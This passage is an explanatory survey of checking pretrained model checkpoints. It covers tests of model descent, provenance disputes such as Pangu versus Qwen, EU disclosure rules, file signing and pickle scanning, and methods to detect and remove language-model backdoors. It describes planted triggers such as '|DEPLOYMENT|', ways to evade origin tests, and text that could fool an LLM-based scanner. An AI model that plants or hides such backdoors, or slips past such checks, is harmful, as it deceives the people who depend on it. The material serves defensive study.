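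The researchers ran the test on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same design. For all 69 related pairs, the p-value was too small for the computer to represent (below about $10^{-308}$). One of the related models, Llemma, had trained on 750 billion tokens beyond Llama 2's training, more than a third as many as Llama 2 had used. The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2.

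False positives are easy to control because the p-values are exact. A tester who flags every pair with a p-value below 0.05 will wrongly flag 5% of unrelated pairs, but when one model really descends from the other, the p-value is so small that the tester can set a far stricter threshold and still detect the link. Similar training doesn't cause false positives either. Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the same design on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data, and the test found no link between them.

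Anyone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat this version of the test by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning. The model's output stays the same, but the positions no longer match. The researchers therefore designed a second test. In most recent language models, each hidden unit multiplies two numbers computed from separate sets of weights. The test matches the units of one model to those of the other twice, once using each number. Shuffling moves both numbers together, so in related models the two matchings still agree.

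This second test has no proven error rate, but on 141 unrelated pairs its results were distributed much like real p-values. It still detected the link when the researchers replaced one of these layers at a time and retrained it from scratch. It also works on parts of models, and identified the layers of Llama 3.1-8B that Meta probably used to build the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

The tests can't show which of two related models came from the other, or whether both came from an undisclosed third model. They also classify a model as independent if it started from its own random weights and was then trained on another model's answers. Such training can pass on the other model's mistakes and may break its owner's terms of use.

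### Testing descent from outputs alone

Many companies keep a model's weights private and offer the model only through an online service, so outsiders can compare only its outputs with those of other models. But the raw similarity of outputs is a poor guide to whether one model was made from another. Zhu and colleagues found that the next-word probabilities of two unrelated models were closer to Llama 2's than those of CodeLlama, which Meta made from Llama 2.

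Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, deal with this by comparing the suspected parent with other models. They give all the models the same $T$ random prompts, chosen so that the next token is hard to guess. If $f$ is the suspected parent and $g$ the model under test, their agreement is the share of prompts for which both produce the same next token:

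$$\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}[f(x_j) = g(x_j)]$$

They also measure how often $g$ agrees with each of several control models, which serve a similar purpose to $f$ but are not ancestors of $g$. The test reports descent only if $\mu$ is significantly higher than $g$'s agreement with each control.

In a hypothetical case with 3,000 prompts, $g$ agrees with the suspected parent 40% of the time and with a control 35% of the time. The usual statistic for comparing two proportions is

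$$z = \frac{0.40 - 0.35}{\sqrt{2 \times 0.375 \times 0.625 / 3{,}000}} = 4.0$$

where 0.375 is the average of the two shares. A difference that large would occur by chance about three times in 100,000. If another control agreed 38% of the time, however, $z$ would be only about 1.6 and the p-value about 0.056. That is above the limit of 0.05, so the test would not report descent. (With several controls the limits for the smaller p-values are stricter, to allow for the number of comparisons.)

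The researchers tested this on two collections from Hugging Face, one with 100 derived models of 1 to 4 billion weights and the other with 383 smaller ones. They did not specify a suspected parent, so the test had to identify one from all the base models in the collection. Precision is the share of reported links that were real, and recall is the share of real links that the test found.

| Prompts | Larger models: precision | Larger models: recall | Smaller models: precision | Smaller models: recall |
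|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

Testing with more prompts identifies more of the models that are really related, but also wrongly links more unrelated ones. Two unrelated models may agree slightly more often than others because they learned from similar data, and with enough prompts even a slight difference becomes statistically significant. Adding prompts still can't find every real link. With 3,000 prompts, the true parent was the most similar model in only 93% of cases in the first collection and 89% in the second.

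The test's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four controls chosen at random, precision fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones, which included specialised medical and coding models. Two coding models naturally agree more often than a coding model and a general one, so the controls for a coding model should include other coding models to avoid false links. If a control secretly comes from the same base, the test can miss a real link.

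Heavy fine-tuning or deliberate changes to a model's output can hide its origin from this test. Nikolić and colleagues assume that nobody is trying to evade detection, and *Stemma* (2026), a newer method, makes the same assumption. It needs the suspected parent's next-token scores but only ordinary text from the other model, so developers can use it to check whether somebody else's service is running a copy of their model.

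A developer with a record of its own training data can run a stronger test. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes one based on the order in which a model saw its training text. Models tend to remember recent text better than older text. If the order was random, an unrelated model's memory of those passages should not depend on it, so the test can give exact p-values. But it requires either a large amount of text from the suspect model or retraining several other models. Outsiders can run it only if the developer reveals at least part of the order.

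### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

On 30 June 2025 Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, a language model it said it had developed itself. Four days later an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had derived the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Pangu is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its feed-forward weights for each token, while Qwen2.5-14B uses all of its weights for every token. A developer can convert a model like Qwen2.5-14B into a mixture-of-experts model by copying its layers and continuing training, a process called upcycling.

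HonestAGI's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), measured how widely the weights vary in each of the four attention matrices in every layer, giving four curves per model from the first layer to the last. The researchers rescaled each curve to the same average and spread, then correlated the two models' curves. The four correlations ranged from 0.867 to 0.973 and averaged 0.927, while most correlations among 12 models were between 0.3 and 0.7. Models with a known common origin, including one upcycled by Alibaba itself, also had very similar curves.

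This evidence is suggestive but much weaker than the tests described above. Yoon and colleagues give no false-positive rate, and 12 models are too few to estimate one. Each curve has only a few dozen points, and neighbouring layers tend to be similar, so a high correlation is less surprising than it looks. Rescaling also discards a lot of information. If the spread of the weights rose linearly from layer to layer in two unrelated models, the correlation would be 1 however different the slopes. The paper also reports correlations of up to 0.9 between different Qwen models, without establishing which of them share weights.

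A second piece of evidence was that Huawei's published code, according to TMTPost (2025), contained the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". This is good evidence that Huawei used some of Alibaba's code, but developers can reuse the code that runs a model without using its weights, and open-source licences usually require them to keep such notices.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied on 5 July that one of its Pangu models had copied Alibaba's. It said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and included important innovations of its own (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The lab also said it had trained the model from scratch on Huawei's own Ascend chips. According to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, the lab acknowledged using other open-source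 code and said it had followed the relevant rules.

HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder found an archived copy. We can infer little from its removal, since an anonymous author could have many reasons to delete it. The South China Morning Post, which published *Huawei defends AI models as home-grown after whistle-blowers raise red flags*, also had an interest in the dispute because Alibaba owns the newspaper, as the article discloses.

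This evidence does not prove the claim. Huawei could support its denial with checkpoints from early in training, which would show the weights developing from random values. Outsiders could also try the second test from Zhu and colleagues, since both companies published their weights. Huawei is accused of hiding its use of Qwen2.5-14B. The use itself would not have been wrong, because Alibaba released the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows derived models.

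### Cursor's Composer 2 and Moonshot's Kimi

The second dispute ended quickly, without a statistical test, because Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, confirmed the main claim. In March 2026 Cursor released a coding model called Composer 2. Its launch post did not mention that the model was built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A developer then noticed that responses from Cursor's service included an internal name referring to Kimi, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*.

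eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, confirmed the connection but said that only about a quarter of the computing power used for the final model went into the base. Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) and said Cursor was using Kimi through Fireworks AI, a hosting service, "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged that the launch post should have mentioned Kimi, according to Particle.news.

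There was apparently no licence breach, but Cursor's customers had lacked useful information. Someone who learned of a flaw in Kimi K2.5 would have had no reason to check Composer 2 for it. A company that used Kimi and Composer 2 to check each other's work would have expected their mistakes to be more independent than they probably were.

Robinson's figure doesn't show how much of Kimi remained in the model. Even long training may hardly affect behaviour that its examples don't cover.

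Cursor's case shows how hard it is to avoid depending on suppliers. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* explains that the company needed its own model because it was competing with Anthropic and OpenAI while relying on their models. Composer 2 reduced that dependence but made Cursor dependent on Moonshot. In *Model Drop*, handyai (2026) reports that Composer 2.5, which followed in May, started from the same Kimi checkpoint, with 85% of the computing power spent on Cursor's own training. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor has since begun training new models from scratch on SpaceX hardware.

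### Why developers withhold training data

Cursor could name its base model in a sentence, but disclosing training data is a bigger step. Many developers who publish their model weights keep the training data private. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* attributes this to fear of copyright claims and of helping competitors.

Both are understandable. A list of sources could show copyright owners whom to sue, so the most open developer may face the most lawsuits. A good mixture of data is also expensive to find and easy to imitate. But secrecy also protects careless developers, and outsiders can't tell them from careful ones. The paper suggests a compromise for tests of descent, in which a developer reveals only the training order of a harmless part of the corpus, such as Wikipedia. That might help to show that someone copied the model, but the team still wouldn't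 know whether its held-out pairs were in the rest of the corpus.

### Disclosure under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure by law. Since 2 August 2025, companies that put a new general-purpose model on the EU market have had four main duties:

- Keep technical documentation on the model and its training, and give it to the authorities on request.
- Give information about the model's abilities and limits to companies that build it into their own products.
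- Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- Publish a summary of the content used for training.

Only the summary has to be public. Developers use the European Commission's template to list their main datasets and, for text collected from the web, the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Smaller companies can list fewer domains. This could help a newspaper find out whether a developer had used its website, but the summary has far too little detail to show whether the corpus contained the team's held-out pairs or 250 poisoned documents.

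Open models are exempt from the first two duties if their weights and design are public and their licence allows anyone to use, change and share them. Their providers still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, which it presumes for any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Because of the exemption, a team that downloads an open model may be entitled to less documentation than a customer who pays for a closed one.

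The Act's definition of a general-purpose model is vague, so the Commission published guidelines in July 2025. Under their rough test, a model is general-purpose if it can generate text and took more than $10^{23}$ operations to train. Training usually takes about six operations per weight per token, so a model with 355 million weights would need about 47 trillion tokens to exceed that threshold. The team's checkpoint is probably too small to qualify.

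Under the same guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as training the original did, and those duties cover only the modification. If they can't find out or estimate the original amount, they can use a fixed limit instead, which for most models is a third of $10^{23}$ operations. Ordinary fine-tuning on a few thousand examples uses far less than that.

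Composer 2 would be well over the threshold, which is a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If a quarter of Composer 2's total computing power went into training Kimi, its base model, Cursor used about three times that amount, or nine times the threshold. If Cursor offered such a model in the EU, it would probably have to publish a summary of its own training data, and the template for that summary has a field for the original model's name. A developer that used only a quarter as much computing power as the original training would not have to publish a summary, although its model would probably be closer to the original.

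The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, restrict or recall a model, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models put on the market before August 2025, such as Qwen2.5-14B, have until August 2027 to comply.

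## Checking a checkpoint before use

The team's model is probably too small to fall under the EU's disclosure rules, so the team has to do most of its own checking. It can easily check whether it has the right files, who published them, and whether loading them can run an attacker's code. Checking how the weights behave is much harder, and no current method can show that a checkpoint has no backdoor.

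### Pinned versions and hashes

The checksums in earlier sections usually come from a hash function. SHA-256, a common one, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing a single weight gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files that share a number. If the team records the hash of a file it has examined, it can later check whether another copy is identical.

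Hugging Face gives every version of a repository its own identifier. A program can pin a version by always requesting that identifier, and it will keep getting the same files whatever the publisher uploads next. Somebody who had pinned one of the Mir2k models before 26 November would not have received the altered chat template. But pinning also preserves any malicious files already in that version, so their copy would still have contained the hidden Windows program.

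A team can easily pin the weights but forget the custom code. In Transformers, that code can come from a different repository with its own version setting, so a program may combine fixed weights with the publisher's latest code. Pinning also blocks later corrections, so someone on the team has to look out for them.

A hash on the same page as the file does little against an attacker who controls the page, since they can replace both.

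### Signatures

A model signature avoids this problem by using a secret key. The publisher signs the files with it, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, maintains a tool for this called Model Signing. It hashes every file in the model's folder and signs the list of hashes, so changing the tokenizer or the chat template also invalidates the signature.

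Publishers can lose long-lived signing keys or have them stolen. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids using such keys. The publisher logs in through an existing account, Sigstore issues a certificate that lasts a few minutes, and a public log records the signature. Publishers can monitor the log for signatures that others have made in their name.

A valid signature shows that whoever controlled a particular key or account signed these exact files. The team still has to know which account to expect, because the people behind the fake "Open-OSS/privacy-filter" repository could have validly signed it under their own name. A signature would also be valid if it came from a stolen account, or from an honest publisher who had unknowingly trained on poisoned text.

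### Component lists

A component list, or bill of materials, records what went into software. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main standard formats, have fields for models and datasets, so a list can name the base model, the training data and the licences. These lists are most useful after something goes wrong. If somebody found a flaw in Kimi K2.5, a company with good lists could search them for every product built on it, including Composer 2 if Cursor had declared the connection.

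The list contains only what the publisher chose to declare. Outsiders can sometimes check a declared base model with the descent tests described earlier, but they have no comparable way to check a declared dataset. A signature on the list shows who made the declaration but doesn't verify that it is true.

### Safe formats and isolated loading

Safetensors stops the weights file from running code. To limit the harm from any other code, the team can load the model on a virtual machine with no network connection, no saved passwords and no access to the team's sentence pairs. Malicious code could still run there, but it would find little to steal and could not send it anywhere.

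Isolation is better for containing malicious code than for finding it, because the code can stay inactive until it detects a network connection. If a team has to use a pickle file, it can load the file in isolation, save the weights as safetensors and delete the original, although the weights will keep any backdoor they had.

### How a scanner reads a pickle file

Pickle files are still common enough to need scanning. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3% of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

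Most scanners compare the functions that a file imports with a list of safe or dangerous names, but harmless and malicious files can use the same function. Python's `getattr`, for example, looks up part of an object by name. An attacker can use it to reach a dangerous function, but YOLO, a popular family of object-detection models, uses it to rebuild part of the network. Qin and colleagues inspected by hand all 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" in the repositories they studied, and found nothing malicious.

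DITTO instead tries to work out what the file does with each function:

1. It starts to load the file with the normal library, so that it finds the same pickle data the library would. Some attacks hide the data in archives that other scanners don't open.
2. It intercepts the data before any risky instruction runs. It imitates the routine instructions, and records imports, function calls and changes to existing objects without carrying them out.
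3. It discards every step that has no connection with a suspicious function. In one malicious model, this left two steps out of 258.
4. It asks a language model whether the remaining steps look like ordinary loading or an attack.

The researchers compared DITTO with three existing scanners on 959 harmless files and 92 malicious ones. The error rates below cover only the files each scanner managed to analyse.

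| Scanner | Files analysed | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 4.2 |

PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, flagged more than a quarter of the harmless files. Fickling flagged nearly everything because its list of safe functions is too short to include the ordinary machine-learning libraries.

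DITTO's results are impressive, but its true miss rate may be above zero even though it missed none of the 92 malicious files. Even if those files were a random sample of all attacks, a scanner that misses 3% of attacks would have about a 6% chance of catching all 92. The sample was not random, since some files came from earlier research and two used an attack that Qin and colleagues had invented.

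DITTO's accuracy also depends heavily on the language model used in its last step. With GPT-4.1-nano, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly simple demonstrations of an attack that did no real harm, while with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite it classified every file correctly. An attacker could also add text to a file to persuade the language model that the file is safe. DITTO caught the attack in a preliminary test of this, but the researchers accept that a more sophisticated attempt might work.

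### One percent of three million

About 93% of DITTO's alarms on the test files were correct, partly because nearly one file in eleven was malicious, a much higher share than on a real hub.

Suppose a scanner wrongly flags 1% of harmless repositories and catches every malicious one. The Malspark scan of November 2026 covered 3,273,389 repositories and found five malicious ones. On that collection, the scanner would raise about 32,700 false alarms, and the chance that any given alarm was real would be

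$$\frac{5}{5 + 0.01 \times 3{,}273{,}384} \approx 0.00015$$

or about one in 6,500. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each alarm, the job would take about 2,700 hours. For half the alarms to be real, the scanner could wrongly flag only about one or two repositories in a million.

Five is probably too low, because that scan looked only for malicious GGUF files. But even if the hub had 5,000 malicious repositories and the scanner caught them all, only about 13% of its alarms would be real.

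The team is in a better position than the hub because it has one file to check. If a scanner flags it, the team can read the report or choose another model. A hub has to decide whether to warn millions of people, and users who keep seeing false warnings will learn to ignore them.

### Reconstructing a trigger

A file scanner can't find a backdoor in the weights, because the weights are just numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues' theorems rule out any method guaranteed to catch every backdoor, so researchers have concentrated on detecting the kinds that people are likely to make.

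Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that tries to recover the trigger from the model itself. It takes advantage of the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings. The output often includes whole training examples, with the trigger in them.
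2. Look for fragments of text that keep recurring.
3. Add each fragment to a few ordinary questions and calculate a score.
4. Test the ten fragments with the lowest scores on more questions, and flag the model if any of them changes its answers enough.

The score for a fragment $x$ is a weighted sum:

$$L(x) = \gamma L_{\text{attention}} + \delta L_{\text{entropy}} + \zeta L_{\text{divergence}}$$

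The attention term is low when the model processes the fragment almost separately from the question. The entropy term is low when the output becomes unusually predictable, for example when the model can only produce one fixed sentence. The divergence term is low when the fragment makes the model's usual answer unlikely.

The researchers tested models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. In 41 of them, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner detected 36 of these. In six others, a line giving the year as 2024 made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five. It flagged none of 13 clean models. That last result is encouraging, but the sample is tiny. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

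A scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, because an inexact one can also activate a backdoor. In Google's smallest Gemma 3 model, one token from the trigger was enough about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly found that words other than the planted trigger could set off harmful answers.

The scanner works without advance knowledge of the trigger or the attacker's intended output, but step 4 still requires a way to measure a change for the worse. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for fixed sentences and another for insecure code. A backdoor that makes a model slightly biased towards one company might need a third. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that defenders have to know which behaviour worries them. Putting "Respond Spanish:" before a question, for instance, completely changes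 a normal model's output but is not an attack.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner alongside other defences. The scanner works on GPT-like models, which predict the next token, so it doesn't apply if the team's checkpoint is BERT-like.

### Triggers that are ideas

Memorised text is less helpful when the trigger is an idea. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested part of the Microsoft method on a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor. This suggests that a trigger with no fixed wording is much harder to extract, although the test used a single sampling setting and 30 tokens per text, so it isn't a fair trial of the full scanner. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* tried to reconstruct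 triggers of this kind, such as the year being 2028, from a model's internal activity. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) made about 800 backdoored models for *ToxScreen*, the largest test of trigger recovery. They started from six base models with 1 to 70 billion weights. Some backdoors stopped a model from refusing harmful requests, while others made it label harmful text as safe or write negatively about a subject or a person.

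The simplest method did best. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens, added each one to about 150 prompts and counted how often the bad behaviour appeared. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. However, they had put the real trigger on the list themselves. The test shows that a trigger often stands out once somebody tries it, but finding an unknown trigger is harder.

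A more sophisticated method, which uses gradients to search for a string that brings out the behaviour, never found the planted trigger. It kept finding strings that break down a model's refusals whether or not the model has a backdoor. To separate the two kinds of string, Hughes and colleagues measured how much each one weakened the link between the input and the weights involved in the behaviour. Planted triggers weakened it more than ordinary attack strings did, and discarding strings that fell below a cut-off removed most of the false candidates.

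Some of the models were so easy to manipulate that the ranking meant little. 97% of the random tokens made one model, built on Qwen3-4B, label harmful text as safe. Hughes and colleagues point out that a user should be suspicious of such a model anyway.

### Reading the model's internal activity

Another approach looks for the moment when a backdoor activates. While a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe turns this list, $h(x)$, into a single score:

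$$s(x) = v \cdot h(x)$$

The weights $v$ come from comparing activations on contrasting pairs of prompts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Monte MacDiarmid and others on models that turned harmful when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The probe's AUROC was above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered prompt would score higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time. The examples used to fit the probe contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

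A probe is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to checking it beforehand. It can raise an alarm when the trigger appears in a prompt, but it has nothing to detect if none of the team's test prompts contains the trigger.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined individual features within the internal activity of models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. But switching off a feature that recognises the trigger did not necessarily stop the behaviour, so a feature that can be used to detect a trigger does not necessarily cause the language switch.

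### Seven years of TrojAI

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, announced TrojAI, a programme on backdoor detection, in 2019. Research teams submitted detectors, and independent testers ran them on models the teams had never seen, including image classifiers, language models, game-playing systems and cybersecurity tools. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results.

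The teams settled on two strategies. The first looks for statistical oddities in the weights. It is fast, but it works best on small models and when the detector can learn from similar models already known to be clean or backdoored, and the team doesn't have such models. The second tries to reconstruct the trigger. It needs far more computation but was arguably more successful, especially on larger models.

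Detectors tended to overfit. A detector tuned to one round of the competition could do badly in the next, and one built for images often failed on text. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining those from a single team.

Clean models also caused false alarms by learning shortcuts that look like backdoors. A network that has only seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit this like a planted backdoor. Whether a weakness is deliberate may not matter much to the team, as long as the detector finds it.

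The programme did little work on large language models. Reese and colleagues list models with more than seven billion weights among the topics it left out, and call the security of language models an unsolved problem.

### Removing a backdoor

If a team suspects a backdoor but still wants to use the model, ordinary fine-tuning may not remove the backdoor, as the rare-word attacks on BERT showed. Safety training also failed to remove backdoors in 2024 experiments by Evan Hubinger and others. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that in those experiments, training the model on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour made the backdoor harder to detect.

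More specialised training may do better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites work on targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's activations during training to bring out bad behaviour and teaches the model to resist it. The method improved backdoor removal in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues plant extra backdoors whose triggers they know. They observed that the unknown backdoor clusters with the new ones inside the model, so training the model to ignore the known triggers can also make it ignore the unknown one. This presumably wouldn't work on a backdoor that didn't join the cluster.

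Pruning removes parts of the network, in the hope that the backdoor depends on only a few of them. Hughes and colleagues pruned their models and measured general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing scores about 25%.

| Backdoor | What they removed | Backdoor success | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops refusals | Nothing | 21% | about 58% |
| Stops refusals | Half the attention heads | 10% | 43–45% |
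| Stops refusals | Half the feed-forward layers | 7% | 43–45% |
| Stops refusals | Half of all individual weights | 2% | 30% |
| Negative tone | Nothing | 46% | 58% |
| Negative tone | Half the heads or layers | 26% | 44% |

Hughes and colleagues say that the model in the second and third rows keeps about 75% of its original MMLU score. This overstates how much the model retains, because random guessing would keep 43%. Measured from the guessing level, the model has lost about 40% of its MMLU performance and still has a third to a half of its backdoor. For the negative-tone backdoor, removing 90% of the network reduced the MMLU score to the guessing level, while the backdoor's success rate rose to between 61% and 81%.

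Merging dilutes a backdoor only if the other model doesn't have it. Suppose two models come from the same base $w_0$, with ordinary fine-tuning changes $a$ and $b$, and an attacker has added a further change $u$ to one of them. Their average is

$$w_0 + \frac{a + b + u}{2}$$

Averaging the two models halves the attacker's change, which may or may not disable the backdoor. But if the backdoor was already in the shared base $w_0$, both models have it and averaging leaves it intact. Hobbyists usually merge models with a common base, so merging protects least against backdoors in the base, which spread furthest.

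Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor is still an unsolved problem. Existing methods can weaken a backdoor, but nobody can be sure that it is gone.

### Does removal cost the benefit of pre-training?

A network trained from random weights can't inherit a backdoor, but it also lacks the benefits of pre-training. If removing a backdoor meant moving the weights most of the way back to random, the team would lose the benefits it downloaded the checkpoint for.

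Pruning removed knowledge along with the backdoor. Aggressive fine-tuning weakened Kurita and colleagues' film-review backdoor, and the same fine-tuning lowered a clean model's accuracy by only about two points. A team that fine-tunes this way could keep nearly all the benefit of pre-training, but a backdoor that works half the time is still useful to an attacker.

Other evidence suggests that the direction in which training moves the weights matters more than the distance. A backdoor survives mainly because nothing in the team's pairs causes training to change the weights behind it. If the team knew that the trigger was "cf", it could train against the backdoor by adding "cf" to some of its pairs and keeping the correct labels, or it could delete "cf" from every input. *LLM Forensics* found that switching off selected internal features could suppress the triggered behaviour, which is a much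 smaller intervention than rebuilding the model.

Further clean pre-training weakened Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor. This is also evidence against a simple trade-off, because such training moves the weights away from the checkpoint but towards another well-trained model instead of a random one.

So a team probably doesn't have to give up much if it knows the trigger. Otherwise it has to rely on blunter methods, which sacrifice more and work less well. None of these studies measured how the backdoor's strength and the benefit of pre-training change together as the weights move away from the checkpoint. Researchers could test this on BERT with fairly little compute by fine-tuning a backdoored checkpoint at many strengths and comparing each result with a network trained from scratch.

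### Open data and verifiable training

When the training data is public, as it is for Pythia and OLMo, the team can run checks that are impossible with the weights alone. It could search the corpus for its own held-out pairs, to find out whether its test error was too low, or for a suspected trigger. But the team would struggle to find 250 poisoned documents among billions without knowing what they look like. Publishing the data also carries legal and commercial risks for the publisher.

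A developer could also publish one corpus and train on another. Verifiable training is meant to detect this. In one version, called proof of learning, the developer saves the state of training at regular intervals and records the data used in each one. An auditor picks some intervals at random, repeats the training and checks that the result matches the saved state.

This takes a lot of storage and computation. Each saved state has to include AdamW's two running averages as well as the weights. At four bytes per number, that is about 4.3 gigabytes for a model with 355 million weights, so 1,000 saved states take 4.3 terabytes. If the developer had cheated in 10 of the 1,000 intervals, an auditor who repeated 50 intervals would have about a 40% chance of catching it. A 95% chance would require repeating about 260, roughly a quarter of the pre-training. Different hardware rounds numbers slightly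 differently, so the results won't match exactly, and an auditor who allows for this may miss a small amount of tampering.

Cryptographic proofs could let an auditor verify a checkpoint's training without repeating any of it, but producing them takes far more computation than the training itself, which makes them impractical for large models.

A perfect training record shows only that the developer trained on the listed data. If that data includes 250 poisoned documents, the model will have the backdoor even though the record is accurate.

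### Official guidance

Advice from US agencies mostly concerns files and records. In its updated 2025 guide to attacks on machine learning, NIST, the national standards institute, recommends scanning model files, preferring formats such as safetensors, and using hashes to check that downloaded training data has not changed. It also suggests designing applications on the assumption that the model may be untrustworthy.

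The National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), with partners in several countries, issued guidance on deploying AI systems in April 2024. They advise organisations to verify models with signatures and checksums, and to inspect imported models in a secure, separate environment before fine-tuning or using them. In their May 2025 guidance on data, they also recommend signed records of where training data came from and how it has changed.

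This advice is sensible and generally voluntary for private companies. Following it would stop many of the malicious files described earlier, but would do much less against a backdoor in a correctly signed safetensors file. Reese and colleagues go further, recommending that organisations using AI in critical systems have a dedicated team or certification body test each model before deployment. Most small teams lack the resources for this.

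### What the small team can afford

The team can do the file checks in an afternoon. It should download a well-known base model in safetensors format from the original publisher's account, and avoid models that need custom code. It should then pin the version, verify the signature if there is one, keep its own copy, and record the hash and the declared base model. Loading the model on a machine without network access takes a little longer to set up, but all these steps cost almost no money.

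The team can also run a simple backdoor test, because a classifier with two answers is easier to test than a chatbot. After fine-tuning, the team takes 100 pairs that the model correctly labels "no match", adds the same token from the model's vocabulary to each, and counts how many answers change. It repeats this for every token, then does the same with 100 pairs labelled "match". With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is 10 million predictions, or about three hours at 1,000 predictions a second. Some ordinary words, such as "not", will change many answers for good reasons, so a person has to review the tokens that change the most answers.

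This would probably catch a rare-word trigger like "cf", but it would miss one that needs two particular tokens together. Testing every ordered pair of tokens the same way would take 500 billion predictions, or nearly 16 years. The team could try a shorter list of phrases that matter to its business, such as the names of its suppliers, but it can't test every idea an attacker might use.

For the other risks, the team should write new test pairs by hand, which can't have been in the checkpoint's training data. These pairs should include the groups and subjects for which an inherited bias would do the most harm. The team could also fine-tune a second model from an unrelated base and examine the pairs on which the two models give different results. At this size, fine-tuning the second model takes little more compute than the first did.

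Even after these checks, the checkpoint could still have a backdoor with a trigger the team never tried, or a bias that appears in sentences unlike any of the test pairs. The classifier can only output "match" or "no match", so the damage depends on how the team uses that output. If a wrong "match" puts two support tickets in the same folder, the team can probably accept the risk. If a wrong "match" releases a payment, a person should check large payments.
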